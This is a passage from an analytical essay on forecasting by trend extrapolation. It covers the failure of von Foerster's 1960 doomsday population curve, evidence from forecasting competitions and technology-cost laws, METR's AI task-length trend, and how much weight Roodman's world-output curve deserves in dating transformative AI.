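| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 9% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 1987 (July) | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6% above |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 | about equal |
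| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 13% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 37% below |
| 2025 (start) | 96 | 8.2 | 91% below |

In Gibbs's Newsweek article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), MacEachern says the curve stopped being accurate around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The actual and predicted populations were so close in those years that the exact date when population fell below the curve depends on whose population estimates one uses.

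The curve succeeded partly because it was too low in 1960. The actual population was 9% above it that year, so the curve took longer to overtake the population. If we scale the curve up to match the 1960 population and keep the same singularity date, it overtakes the actual population in about 1985.

### Why the failure took so long to show

Population growth peaked in 1968, 25 years before the totals crossed. The delay makes sense if we compare growth rates as well as totals.

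| Decade | Annual growth on the curve | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 1990s | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 2000s | 4.7% | 1.3% |

In the 1960s the population was already above the curve and growing faster than it, so the gap widened. Taagepera suggests this was partly because the population was making up for the losses of the Second World War. The two grew equally fast in the 1970s. The gap started to shrink in the 1980s and closed in about 1993.

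By then the world's population had to grow by about 3% a year to stay on the curve. That was the rate in sub-Saharan Africa in 1987, and about double the rate elsewhere. Staying on the curve later became impossible. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population would have had to double every six months by the end of 2025, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. Anyone could have worked out in 1960 that growth had to leave the curve before 2026, but it was hard to predict when, or whether the cause would be famine, crowding or choice.

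In 1987, total world population still fit von Foerster's curve well, but a check of growth rates would have shown that growth was slowing when the curve implied it should be speeding up. Roodman's output curve already fails that check, since it implies more than twice the actual growth rate. Von Foerster's curve overstated growth by a similar factor in the 1990s, although in 1960 population was growing faster than the curve implied.

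### A joke with a remedy in it

The anniversary prompted several writers to ask how seriously von Foerster had meant the prediction. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that the exact day was a birthday joke, and pointed to the margin of 5.5 years either side. MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician. In an early plan, humanity would "choke" to death that day. In the published version, our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", wording that MacEachern finds clearer and funnier.

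In 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall reassessed the article in *Science*. Rocha (2026) writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall describes the article's innovative modelling, early successes and eventual failure, but misses the irony. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. As Rocha understands it, the larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt, and that people should deliberately limit population growth before the planet's resources limited it.

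The paper supports much of this reading. It ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, and says that keeping the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. Still, von Foerster defended the mathematics for years, and nothing in the fitted equation represents adaptation, so a reader in 1960 could reasonably have taken the date as a serious warning.

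Cohen says the prediction failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." The equation didn't allow for this, but the article recommends it. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. What happened was much closer to the article's recommendation than to its curve, although no single authority controlled the population through a peoplo-stat.

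A housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, had seen how this could happen. After reading about doomsday in TIME, she wrote to von Foerster in November 1960. In the letter, which MacEachern quotes, she argued that overpopulation would soon cease to be a problem if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster, whose equation left out this factor, wrote back in full agreement.

The article also extended a second pattern. Technology had kept people fed for over 100 generations, so von Foerster and colleagues concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would do so for at least three more. DeGeurin judges that they were right, since human ingenuity has kept most of the world fed. Both patterns had held for two thousand years but only one continued, so the length of the record didn't show which would last.

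### How little the good fit revealed

Taagepera's work explains more exactly why the fit gave no warning. When the same kind of equation is fitted to the averaged population estimates from 400 to 1900, k is 0.70 and the curve reaches infinity in 1980. Between 1958 and 1979, various researchers fitted data that ran past 1900 and got dates from 2005 to 2027. Taagepera thinks these dates were too late because population had already begun to fall behind its old path. The curve fitted to data up to 1900 predicts 3.2 billion people in 1950, but there were about 2.5 billion.

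If Taagepera is right, von Foerster's data already contained the slowdown, and the fitting method converted it into a later doomsday date. Roodman's date also moved later once the fit included data from after 2000. The starting point also matters, because Taagepera leaves out the first four centuries, when population hardly grew. Whatever the reason, choosing different years moves the date by 47 years, far more than the stated margin of 5.5 years.

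Taagepera then modified the equation so that population levels off at about 10.2 billion instead of becoming infinite. Up to 1900, the two versions differ by less than 0.8%. Historical population estimates are much less accurate than that, so nobody could have used them to tell which version was right. The modified curve gives 8.3 billion people for 2030, and the world reached that number about four years early. This is a respectable result, but Taagepera chose the curve after the slowdown had become obvious.

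Some people did expect the slowdown. In *The Numbers Game*, a chapter of a 1972 book, the science editor John Maddox complained that the gloomiest arguments about population relied on arithmetic that was "misleading in its simplicity". He saw signs that social forces would check the fastest-growing populations within a few decades. Those signs came from how people were living, which a series of world population totals would not have shown.

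### The curve against other forecasts

Even so, the curve missed the 1990 population by only 5%, which is a good result for a curve with three fitted numbers and no information about ages, births or deaths. Some of the demographers' forecasts were worse. In 1951 the United Nations forecast a 1980 population of about 3.0 to 3.6 billion. The curve gives 4.0 billion, and the real figure was 4.4 billion.

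But the United Nations had revised its forecasts before von Foerster's article appeared. Its 1958 medium projection was about 3.8 billion for 1975 and 6.3 billion for 2000, closer to the actual population than the curve was in both years. A projection from the mid-1970s also gave about 6.3 billion for 2000, when the actual population was 6.0 billion. So the curve beat some detailed forecasts, but mainly those made before demographers recognised how fast the population was growing after the war.

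A simpler model assumes a constant growth rate. By Taagepera's figures, population grew about 1.85% a year in the 1950s. The table projects population forward from 1960 at that rate.

| Year | Doomsday curve (billions) | Constant 1.85% growth (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 10.0 | 8.2 |

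Projections that assumed constant growth were closer to the actual population in every one of these years. The comparison slightly favours them, because they start from the actual population in 1960 and use later estimates of growth in the 1950s. But it suggests that the curve predicted fairly well for thirty years mostly because population kept growing at close to 2% a year, which many other methods would also have predicted. The curve differed from those methods in assuming that growth would keep accelerating. That assumption produced the date, but growth had stopped accelerating within a decade of publication.

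## When trend fits predict well

Preferring a causal model to the growth curve assumes that knowing what causes something helps to predict it. Forecasters have tested this assumption many times, and very simple rules have often predicted better than models built on respectable theory. The failure of the 1960 population curve doesn't show that causal models predict better, because one of the projections that beat it used the even simpler assumption of constant growth.

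### Forecasting competitions

In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared simple and sophisticated methods of forecasting a series from its past figures. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that a simple rule, which assumed the next figure would equal the last one after adjusting for the season, beat the leading statistical method of the day by 1.4%, and that many statisticians disliked this result.

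Makridakis then turned the comparison into a series of open competitions. The first, in 1982, compared 21 methods on up to 1,001 economic series. Its findings were similar, as were those of the second, in 1993. In the third, in 2000, a method that was still simple beat the sophisticated one by 1%.

The fourth competition, M4, used 100,000 series and reversed the pattern. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a mixture of traditional smoothing and a neural network that was 9.4% more accurate than a benchmark that averaged several simple methods. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) reports that complex methods also won the next competition and recent contests on the data-science website Kaggle. One reason it gives is that these methods can learn from many series at once ("cross-learning"), which a forecaster with a single series can't do.

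The 1982 M-Competition showed that simple extrapolation could match complicated extrapolation. It did not test trends against theories, although people sometimes cite the early competitions as evidence that trends do better. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* points out that the contest included only methods that extend a series from its own past, because the organisers had no data on causes. The forecast horizons were also short, at most six years even in M4.

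### Exchange rates and sudden breaks

Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff ran a more direct test of causal models in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). They fitted three leading theories of what determines exchange rates to data from the 1970s, then forecast the dollar's value against the mark, the pound and the yen up to a year ahead. They compared these forecasts with those of a random walk, which in its simplest form predicts that the rate will stay where it is today.

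Meese and Rogoff gave the theories a large advantage by supplying the actual later values of interest rates and money supplies, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. The theories still did no better than the random walk.

This counts against trusting a model just because its theory is respectable, but it doesn't support trend fitting. Meese and Rogoff also tested methods that projected patterns from past exchange rates, and those failed to beat the random walk too. Exchange rates are unusually hard to predict because traders who spot a pattern can profit from it, and their trades tend to remove it. For a similar reason, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, assume that government bond yields will stay at their present levels. They remark that with better forecasts they could get rich by trading.

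In the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry offered a general explanation for such defeats, arguing that forecasts fail badly mainly when the average level or growth rate of something shifts. Suppose a bakery sells about 100 loaves a day until a nearby office closes and sales fall to 70. A model fitted to the old figures keeps predicting a return to about 100 and is wrong day after day, while a baker who expects yesterday's sales to repeat is wrong only on the first day.

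A model can therefore describe the causes of normal variation correctly and still forecast less accurately than a cruder rule after a break. Clements and Hendry's remedy is to adjust the forecast towards the latest figures, even when the forecaster doesn't know what changed.

Roodman's growth curve has the same problem as the bakery model, because it implies growth at more than twice the actual rate. Davidson's reruns started from recent growth rates, which delayed the predicted arrival of 30% growth by decades. This is close to the remedy that Clements and Hendry recommend. It corrects the starting point, but the reruns still assume that growth will begin to rise at once.

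### A search for useful population theory

Most population forecasters leave out theory, though plenty is available. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1982) examined whether using it would help. He went through the main explanations of birth rates, including education, income, parents' ambitions for their children and the cost of a mother's time, and found very little that a forecaster could use.

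Few of these theories were wrong, and timing was one of the main difficulties. Keyfitz was certain that births would fall in poor countries once deaths had fallen, but theory couldn't determine whether this would take five years or 30. The longer delay could make the later population more than twice as large.

Other theories required forecasters to predict something else first. If education lowers birth rates, for example, they have to predict education. Two sound theories can also imply opposite changes in birth rates. The theory that couples have more children when they are better off than their parents were fitted the baby boom of the 1950s. But from the 1960s more women wanted careers, which pushed births down, and nobody could calculate in advance which effect would be stronger.

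Keyfitz concluded that forecasters "cannot afford to be ashamed of extrapolating" the regularities of the past. A forecast can succeed without causal knowledge for as long as the regularity lasts, though governments need that knowledge to judge the effect of a policy such as raising the minimum age of marriage.

Birth forecasts also show where this approach fails. In many of today's rich countries, birth rates fell from about 1870 to 1935, and throughout that period forecasters could predict with reasonable safety that the decline would continue the next year. The baby boom then reversed the trend. In the working paper *Can Theory Improve Population Forecasts?* (1982), Keyfitz observes that forecasters without secure knowledge of causes miss the turning points. The forecasts of the 1930s and 1940s were far too low for rich countries because of the boom, and too low for poor ones because death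 rates then fell dramatically.

Given these findings, critics can't dismiss the curve merely because it doesn't explain what causes growth. But a new growth explosion would be a turning point, and extrapolation does worst at turning points. Dating one is as much a problem for causal models of AI and growth as for the curve, because theories that explain turning points well in hindsight have rarely dated them in advance.

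### Sixty-two technologies

The best evidence for extrapolation comes from the cost of manufactured goods. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, beer and solar panels, with records spanning 10 to 39 years. They tested six proposed laws by hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data available at some past date and checking its predictions against what happened next.

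Of these laws, Wright's gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, holds that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a steady percentage each year.

They performed almost equally well because production also tended to grow exponentially. If cost falls at a rate m and total production grows at a rate r, then

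cost ∝ production^(−m/r).

For example, if cost falls by 10% a year while production grows by 30% a year, the exponent is about −1/3, so each doubling of production cuts the cost by about a fifth. As long as both rates hold, nobody can tell from the data whether cost depends on time or on the amount produced. The output and population rules for economic growth were hard to tell apart for a similar reason until the nineteenth century.

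*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of the two laws is off by a lot, the other is usually off by a similar amount in the same direction. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence for either.

How well a law fit past data was a poor guide to how well it forecast. One of the six laws, which combined Moore's with Wright's, fit past data well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their main comparison. Another law with an extra adjustable number did worse at long horizons, probably for the same reason.

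### How error grows with the horizon

A forecast is much more useful if its likely error is known. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived the likely error of forecasts based on Moore's law and tested the result on 53 technologies. They treated each technology's cost as a random walk with a trend, meaning that every year the cost changes by a steady percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. A forecast starts from the latest cost and assumes it will keep changing at the average rate of recent years.

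Two things then go wrong. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has estimated the trend imperfectly from a short record. If the forecaster uses m yearly changes and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m),

measured in units of the squared size of a typical yearly shock. The h comes from new shocks and the h²/m from the error in the trend. The second term overtakes the first when h is larger than m, that is, when the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back.

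| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The table gives errors as multiples of a typical yearly shock. Using a record about three times as long roughly halves the error when forecasting 20 years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. After they corrected for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the real one well. Some technologies had abrupt changes of trend, but these were too small or too rare to spoil the forecasts overall.

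This result is impressive, but the choice of technologies may make it look better than it is. The database had 66, and Farmer and Lafond left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of the period would not have known which ones to leave out. Beyond 11 years, costs also seemed to fall more slowly than the trend implied, though few records were long enough to test this.

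The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond expected the fall to continue. They still gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. That figure takes into account the errors in forecasts for dozens of other technologies. Roodman's fitted model makes an explosion nearly certain, but no comparable record of forecast errors supports that probability.

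### Where causal models of energy went wrong

Solar power also allows a comparison between trend fits and models that try to represent causes. Integrated assessment models simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together, and the United Nations' climate panel relies heavily on them. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that these models used to substantially overestimate the future cost of renewable energy, while forecasts based on past costs did quite well.

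The two approaches now agree more closely. Across about 570 scenarios from 13 of the models, projected wind power costs are spread roughly evenly around Baumgärtner and Farmer's central forecast. For solar power, 85% of the scenarios project costs above the central forecast. Several assume less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has.

Most of the remaining gap arises because many scenarios start from an outdated cost for solar power. Correcting that figure brings most of them close to the trend forecasts. So part of the trend forecasts' advantage may come from newer data, and a causal model with an up-to-date starting point might predict about as well.

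Wind power shows how a dependable trend can change. Turbine costs have fallen about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, including installation, have stayed roughly flat for almost three decades. Larger turbines produce cheaper power but are probably harder to install.

Suppose a wind turbine costs $900 per kilowatt and everything else costs $600. If only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year, the total cost falls by 2.4% a year at first. After 50 years the turbine costs $117, and the total is falling by only 0.7% a year, even though the turbine is still getting cheaper at the same rate. For this reason, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to level off near $35. Both main costs of solar power have been falling by about 12% a year, and they expect solar power to reach about $8.

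We can split world output in the same way, into population and income per person. Population growth is slowing and income per person in the richest countries is growing steadily, so projecting the two separately gives no reason to expect world output to accelerate.

If solar and wind power kept spreading at their present pace, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Moore's and Wright's laws will then give different forecasts for the first time. Under plausible scenarios, Wright's law puts solar power at $12–15 in 2050, compared with $8 under Moore's law. That difference is small beside the uncertainty in either forecast, which is a good reason to trust their general direction. The output and population rules for economic growth already differ by much more.

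### An epidemic curve

Roodman compares the growth curve with a hump-shaped Covid-19 curve that soon proved too low. On 8 April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) used that Covid-19 curve to project about 60,000 American deaths by early August. The United States passed that number before the end of April, and by early August more than 150,000 people had died.

On the fitted curve, deaths fell about as quickly as they had risen. That had happened in Wuhan, under a very strict lockdown, but American deaths fell slowly. In early May the institute added a model of how the virus spreads from person to person and raised its projection for early August to about 134,000 deaths, which was still too low but much closer.

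Transmission models were not reliably accurate either. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London calculated that 2.2 million Americans might die if nobody acted to slow the virus. People did act, so events could not confirm or refute the figure. It still let governments compare policies, which Keyfitz thought was the best use of causal knowledge. When Estee Cramer and colleagues later compared many teams' forecasts of American deaths, some from statistical models and some from transmission models, a combination of all the forecasts was the most consistently accurate because it averaged many different approaches rather than relying on one kind.

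The first IHME curve lacked a mechanism, and it was fitted to only a few weeks of American data and hardly any completed outbreaks. It also had to predict when deaths would peak and how fast they would then fall. Standard growth theory gives Roodman's curve a possible mechanism, but there are still no completed cases to fit it to, and it too has to predict a turning point.

### The length of tasks that AI can do

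A more recent extrapolation concerns AI directly. METR, a research organisation in California, gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025.

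Three more doublings would have brought it to nearly seven hours in November 2026. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was already more than ten hours. METR had noted in 2025 that the pace since 2024 looked quicker, with a doubling about every four months. That trend gives nearly seven hours for February 2026, which is within the margin of error of the Opus 4.6 estimate.

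The long trend predicted the direction of progress correctly but underestimated its speed. Most people who expected progress to stall would have done worse. Still, two reasonable readings of the same record soon lead to very different dates. Starting from 50-minute tasks in February 2025, if task length doubles every seven months, it reaches a month of human work in 2029, and if it doubles every four months, it gets there in 2027.

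The measurements also get less precise as the systems improve. METR has few tasks that take people more than a day, so the range around its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from several hours to several days. Critics also point out that the tasks come with clear instructions and often an automatic check of the answer, whereas much real work depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing goals.

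The trend may also depend on causes that can't continue indefinitely. Companies have been increasing the computing power they use to train AI much faster than the economy grows, and at some point they will run short of money, chips or electricity. But AI that speeds up AI research could make the trend steeper. Past data are little help in predicting either change.

Even a perfect forecast of task length would not date transformative AI, because someone would still have to decide what length is enough. But task length does measure AI's abilities, and new models provide a test of the forecast every few months. The growth curve measures economic growth, which AI has not yet visibly affected.

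### How the growth curve compares

The successful forecasts all extended trends that were already under way, and the causes of those trends kept operating. Each horizon was short compared with the record, the data were reasonably good, and there were many similar series on which to test the method.

| Forecast | Many similar series | Short horizon for the record | Stable causes | Good data | No turning point to predict |
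|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology costs | yes | mostly | mostly | mostly | yes |
| Falling births in rich countries, 1870–1935 | some | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| First IHME curve for US deaths | no | no | no | partly | no |
| Length of tasks AI can do | few | for a year or two | partly | partly | yes, so far |
| Long-run growth curve | no | better than it looks | no | partly | no |

The growth curve does worst on the number of similar series. Farmer and Lafond used 53 technologies to estimate how far such forecasts usually miss, but there is only one world economy. Countries don't count as separate trials, because they trade and copy one another's inventions. Kremer's five isolated regions come closest, but nobody has a usable series of output for them.

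Roodman tested the curve on 14 past dates, which is more than many long-range forecasters do. For technology costs, actual errors matched the predicted spread after a single correction. For world output, the errors came in runs, with growth surprisingly high at first and surprisingly low later. Correcting for the way good and bad years cluster might account for part of this pattern, but it would also widen the range around 2047.

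The forecast horizon is short relative to the historical record, which favours the fit more than critics usually allow. The record is far longer than the forecast in years, though years are a doubtful measure because growth was once so slow. The record is also long in doublings of output. World output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BCE, and with an exponent of 0.55, growth would rise from 3% to 30% over about six more doublings. Many of the technology forecasts that worked extrapolated much further relative to their records.

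That advantage depends on one process having produced the whole record. If the causes changed with the demographic transition, the relevant record covers only the most recent doublings. Output has doubled about three times since 1960, without any lasting acceleration. In that case, a forecast six doublings ahead would span twice as many doublings as the record it is based on. The case for stable causes is weak because extra output no longer leads to larger families.

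Poor data do less harm than one might expect. The technology figures also vary in quality. They include the price of a television set, for example, but sets improved so much that this is the price of a different product in each decade. Farmer and Lafond reasonably argue that better figures would probably have made their forecasts look more accurate. For the growth curve, errors in the ancient figures hardly move the singularity date if they all run in the same direction, though the choice between annual and ten-yearly figures after 1950 matters much more.

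Another advantage of the curve is that it has only four adjustable numbers. The technology studies suggest that extra ones often make forecasts worse, so a more elaborate growth equation would probably predict less well, even if it fit the past better.

A more serious problem is that the growth forecast requires a turning point. The fitted curve continues the trend of the past 12,000 years taken together, but over the past 60 years growth has been steady or slowing slightly. To reach the forecast 30%, growth would first have to start accelerating. None of the successful forecasts had to predict a change like that.

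The curve's forecasts would be more trustworthy if world growth rose clearly above 5% and kept rising, because the curve would again be extending an acceleration already under way. However, the warning might be short if Erdil is right that past transitions became visible only shortly beforehand.

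## How much weight the curve deserves in dating transformative AI

World growth is still closer to 3% than to 5%, and the date the curve gives depends heavily on the growth rate it starts from.

### How the starting rate moves the date

Roodman's fitted model predicts growth of about 7% in 2020 because it calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from recent growth rates. When Davidson made it start from lower rates, the median first year of 30% growth moved from 2043 to as late as 2110 or beyond.

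A short calculation reproduces this pattern. An economy on the curve that is growing at rate g reaches the singularity after 1/(B · g) years. With B at 0.55, about six of those years come after growth has passed 30%. Leaving them out gives

years until 30% growth = (1/B) · (1/g − 1/0.30).

| Growth in 2020 | Years until 30% growth | Year by this formula | Median year in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
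| 7% | 20 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 46 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 85 | 2105 | 2110 or later |

The simulations include chance events and give dates a few years later than the formula does. From a start of 2%, growth takes 39 years to reach 3.5%, another 26 to reach 7%, and 20 more to reach 30%. Roodman's model leaves out the slow part of this rise, on the assumption that it has already happened.

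Davidson warns that these adjustments may overcorrect. If growth in recent decades has been unusually slow, it could recover quickly, and the early part of the acceleration would then take far less than 65 years. The 2% starting rate, based on recent growth in the richest countries, is also low for the world as a whole, because poorer countries are catching up and growing faster. The recent world average of 3.5% seems a fairer starting rate.

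In the longer study of explosive growth, Davidson also built a new model that starts from the actual growth rate. Each time world output doubles, the model changes the growth rate by an amount drawn at random from the changes seen over past doublings. On average, the growth rate rose by about 40% with each doubling. If growth is 3.5% during the next doubling, 4.9% during the one after, and so on, it passes 30% after seven doublings, which take about 65 years. That puts explosive growth around 2085, close to the simulated median of 2082. The model's 80% range is 2035 to 2870, much wider than the 2034 to 2065 range from Roodman's model.

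When Davidson also gave less weight to older data, the median moved to about 2090, and the model gave a 15% chance that growth never becomes explosive. Explosive growth by 2100 remained likely without the data from before 1300, but not without the data from before 1600. So even this more cautious forecast depends on estimates of output in the late Middle Ages. Davidson thinks the new model is a better outside view than Roodman's original, but does not take the exact dates seriously.

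### A date that keeps receding

Kokotajlo's *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* lists the singularity dates that Roodman's model gives with data up to different years.

| Data up to | Singularity date | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2045 | – |
| 1960 | 2020 | 25 years earlier |
| 1970 | 2010 | 10 years earlier |
| 1980 | 2014 | 4 years later |
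| 1990 | 2022 | 8 years later |
| 2000 | 2031 | 9 years later |
| 2010 | 2038 | 7 years later |
| 2019 | 2047 | 9 years later |

Between 1970 and 2019, the predicted date of the singularity moved 37 years later, so it came only 12 years closer. Between 2010 and 2019, it stayed 28 years away. Kokotajlo compares this to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. Four of the dates in the table have already passed.

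The projected date has moved earlier as well as later. Adding the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s to the model's data moved it from 2045 to 2010, so another fast decade or two could move it earlier again.

Some of the recent delay would have happened even if Roodman had not refitted the model. With B at 0.55, each doubling of output shortens the remaining wait by about a third. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which on the 2019 fit cut the wait from about 41 years to 28. The wait fell by only 13 years over those 19 years, so the date slipped by six years. The other ten years of delay since 2000 came from the refit, because slow growth also lowered the estimate of B from 0.60 to 0.55.

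If output keeps growing at 3% a year, both effects will continue. Davidson points out that anyone who had used the model to predict explosive growth over the past few decades would have been wrong repeatedly. Kokotajlo advises moving the median well past the model's date and greatly widening the range. On this view, growth will probably stay slow and the date will probably keep receding, but a faster period could begin at any time, and transformative AI might start it. This advice is sensible, but the resulting forecast provides very little information about when transformative AI will arrive.

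### Weight as a calculation

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on the curve alone can still give it a share of the forecast. If w is that share, then

chance of explosive growth = (1 − w) × chance from other evidence + w × chance from the curve.

Suppose other evidence gives a 15% chance of explosive growth by 2050 and the curve gives 65% (Roodman's fitted model gives about 70%). With a weight of 5% on the curve, the combined chance is 0.95 × 15% + 0.05 × 65%, or 17.5%. Raising the weight to 30% raises the combined chance to 30%.

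The choice of curve can matter as much as the weight given to it. A curve that starts from today's growth gives a much lower chance of transformative AI by 2050, perhaps 25%.

| Weight on the curve | If the curve gives 65% | If the curve gives 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 5% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 45% | 21% |

If the forecaster uses the slower curve, even a weight of 60% adds only six percentage points.

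The effect of a small weight also depends on the other evidence. Giving the curve 5% weight barely changes the estimate of a forecaster who starts at 15%. A forecaster who starts at 0.1%, as an economist extending twentieth-century growth might, ends up at about 3.3%, more than thirty times as high. The curve therefore matters mainly to people who have not yet thought much about AI, and much less to those who already have a considered view of when AI will be able to do research.

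The right weight may also depend on the target year. Judging by the growth record alone, Davidson would rely mostly on the steady growth of the past century for the near future, because those data are recent and reliable. He would give the long acceleration more weight for more distant dates. That makes the curve least useful for the next few decades, when Roodman's version predicts an explosion.

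### What the weight measures

One way to set the curve's weight is by its track record. Davidson reports that world output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 always fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the range Roodman's model predicted from earlier data. No single result is very surprising. But suppose a forecaster began with a weight of 30% on the curve and 70% on steady growth, and each of the four results was twice as probable under steady growth as under the curve. Together the results would favour steady growth by a factor of 16, and the weight on the curve would fall to under 3%.

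That calculation treats the four results as independent, but they aren't, because slow decades tend to follow one another. If they carry only as much information as two independent results, the weight falls to about 10%. The record is therefore a reason to lower the weight, but not to zero. It also can't show whether a new cause will speed up growth.

The weight can also represent the probability that the process behind the curve will be running again by the target year. In that process, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. If the demographic transition broke this loop, something would have to restart it in time. AI is the leading candidate, so choosing the weight already involves a forecast about AI.

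For example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will restart the loop in 2035, and that otherwise it will not do so before 2050. If growth then jumped to the rate on Roodman's curve, it would take about 14 more years to reach 30%, so the chance of explosive growth by 2050 would be about even. If the loop doesn't restart, the forecaster allows a 2% chance of explosive growth from some other cause. The total is

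0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%.

If the chance that AI restarts the loop is 40% instead of 20%, the total rises to about 21%. The 20% has to come from evidence about AI, because the curve supplies only the 50%, which is an estimate of how fast growth would speed up after the restart.

In the earlier example, the 15% from other evidence probably already included the chance that AI causes explosive growth, so a forecaster who then gives the curve a 30% weight because AI might restart the loop counts that chance twice. Only the chance of a restart from some other, unforeseen cause justifies raising the 15%, and that chance is probably small for the next 25 years.

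### The weights people defend

Davidson gives Roodman's curve little weight in dating AI and more in judging what could follow it. If AI becomes a good substitute for human workers, he would trust projections somewhere between Roodman's model and his own slower one, though he doubts that any model can reliably predict growth in that case. Without such AI, he would trust the standard forecasts of slow growth. He estimates about a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100, depending mainly on when AI arrives and what it can do. His view assumes that growth stopped accelerating because richer people stopped having larger families, and that AI workers could contribute to the economy much as those extra people did.

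Roodman proposes no particular weight for the curve. In the technical paper, Roodman does not presume that the outside view should dominate, and writes that forecasters need not combine the outside and inside views in a formula, since the disagreement between them may help most. But Roodman has also argued that giving the curve even a slight weight makes extreme outcomes much more probable than conventional forecasts allow. To accept this argument, a forecaster has to believe that the old pattern has a real chance of returning, and has to face a decision in which unlikely extremes matter.

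Roodman's curve deserves more weight than an invented one because it fits a long record fairly well and growth theory can explain its shape. The size of its effect on the forecast doesn't justify the weight, since giving even 1% to any curve that ends in an explosion makes an explosion more probable. Growth theory, however, supports a future explosion mainly if something replaces the population that used to grow with output, so the forecaster still has to judge whether AI could do that.

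Karnofsky relies on the history least, using it mainly to show that growth has not always been constant. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he says that a few separate jumps would be enough to show this, although they would make his case a bit weaker than a smooth acceleration. Anyone who accepts that growth was far faster in 1950 than in 1500 can accept this point, even if they reject Roodman's equation.

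Many economists give the long-run curve no weight, often without having considered it. Davidson reviewed two statistical forecasts that assume growth fluctuates around a fixed long-run average. They put average growth to 2100 at about 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so growth of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations above the average. Davidson observes that such a model would find a constant long-run average even in data that clearly accelerated. Its near-zero chance of explosive growth therefore follows from its design rather than from the data.

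A better argument for giving the curve no weight is that the economy changed permanently around 1900, so only later data are relevant. The demographic transition makes this quite plausible for growth without AI. But ruling out explosive growth also requires believing that AI won't change the economy on a similar scale, and we can't determine that from twentieth-century data.

Someone can also ignore the curve and still consistently expect explosive growth. Kokotajlo prefers forecasts based on AI itself, which could give an early date or a late one. People who give the curve no weight therefore agree about where to look for evidence, but they can still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.

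### Whether, how fast and when

Much of this disagreement fades if we ask separately whether growth can accelerate again, how fast it would accelerate once AI could do research, and when that will begin.

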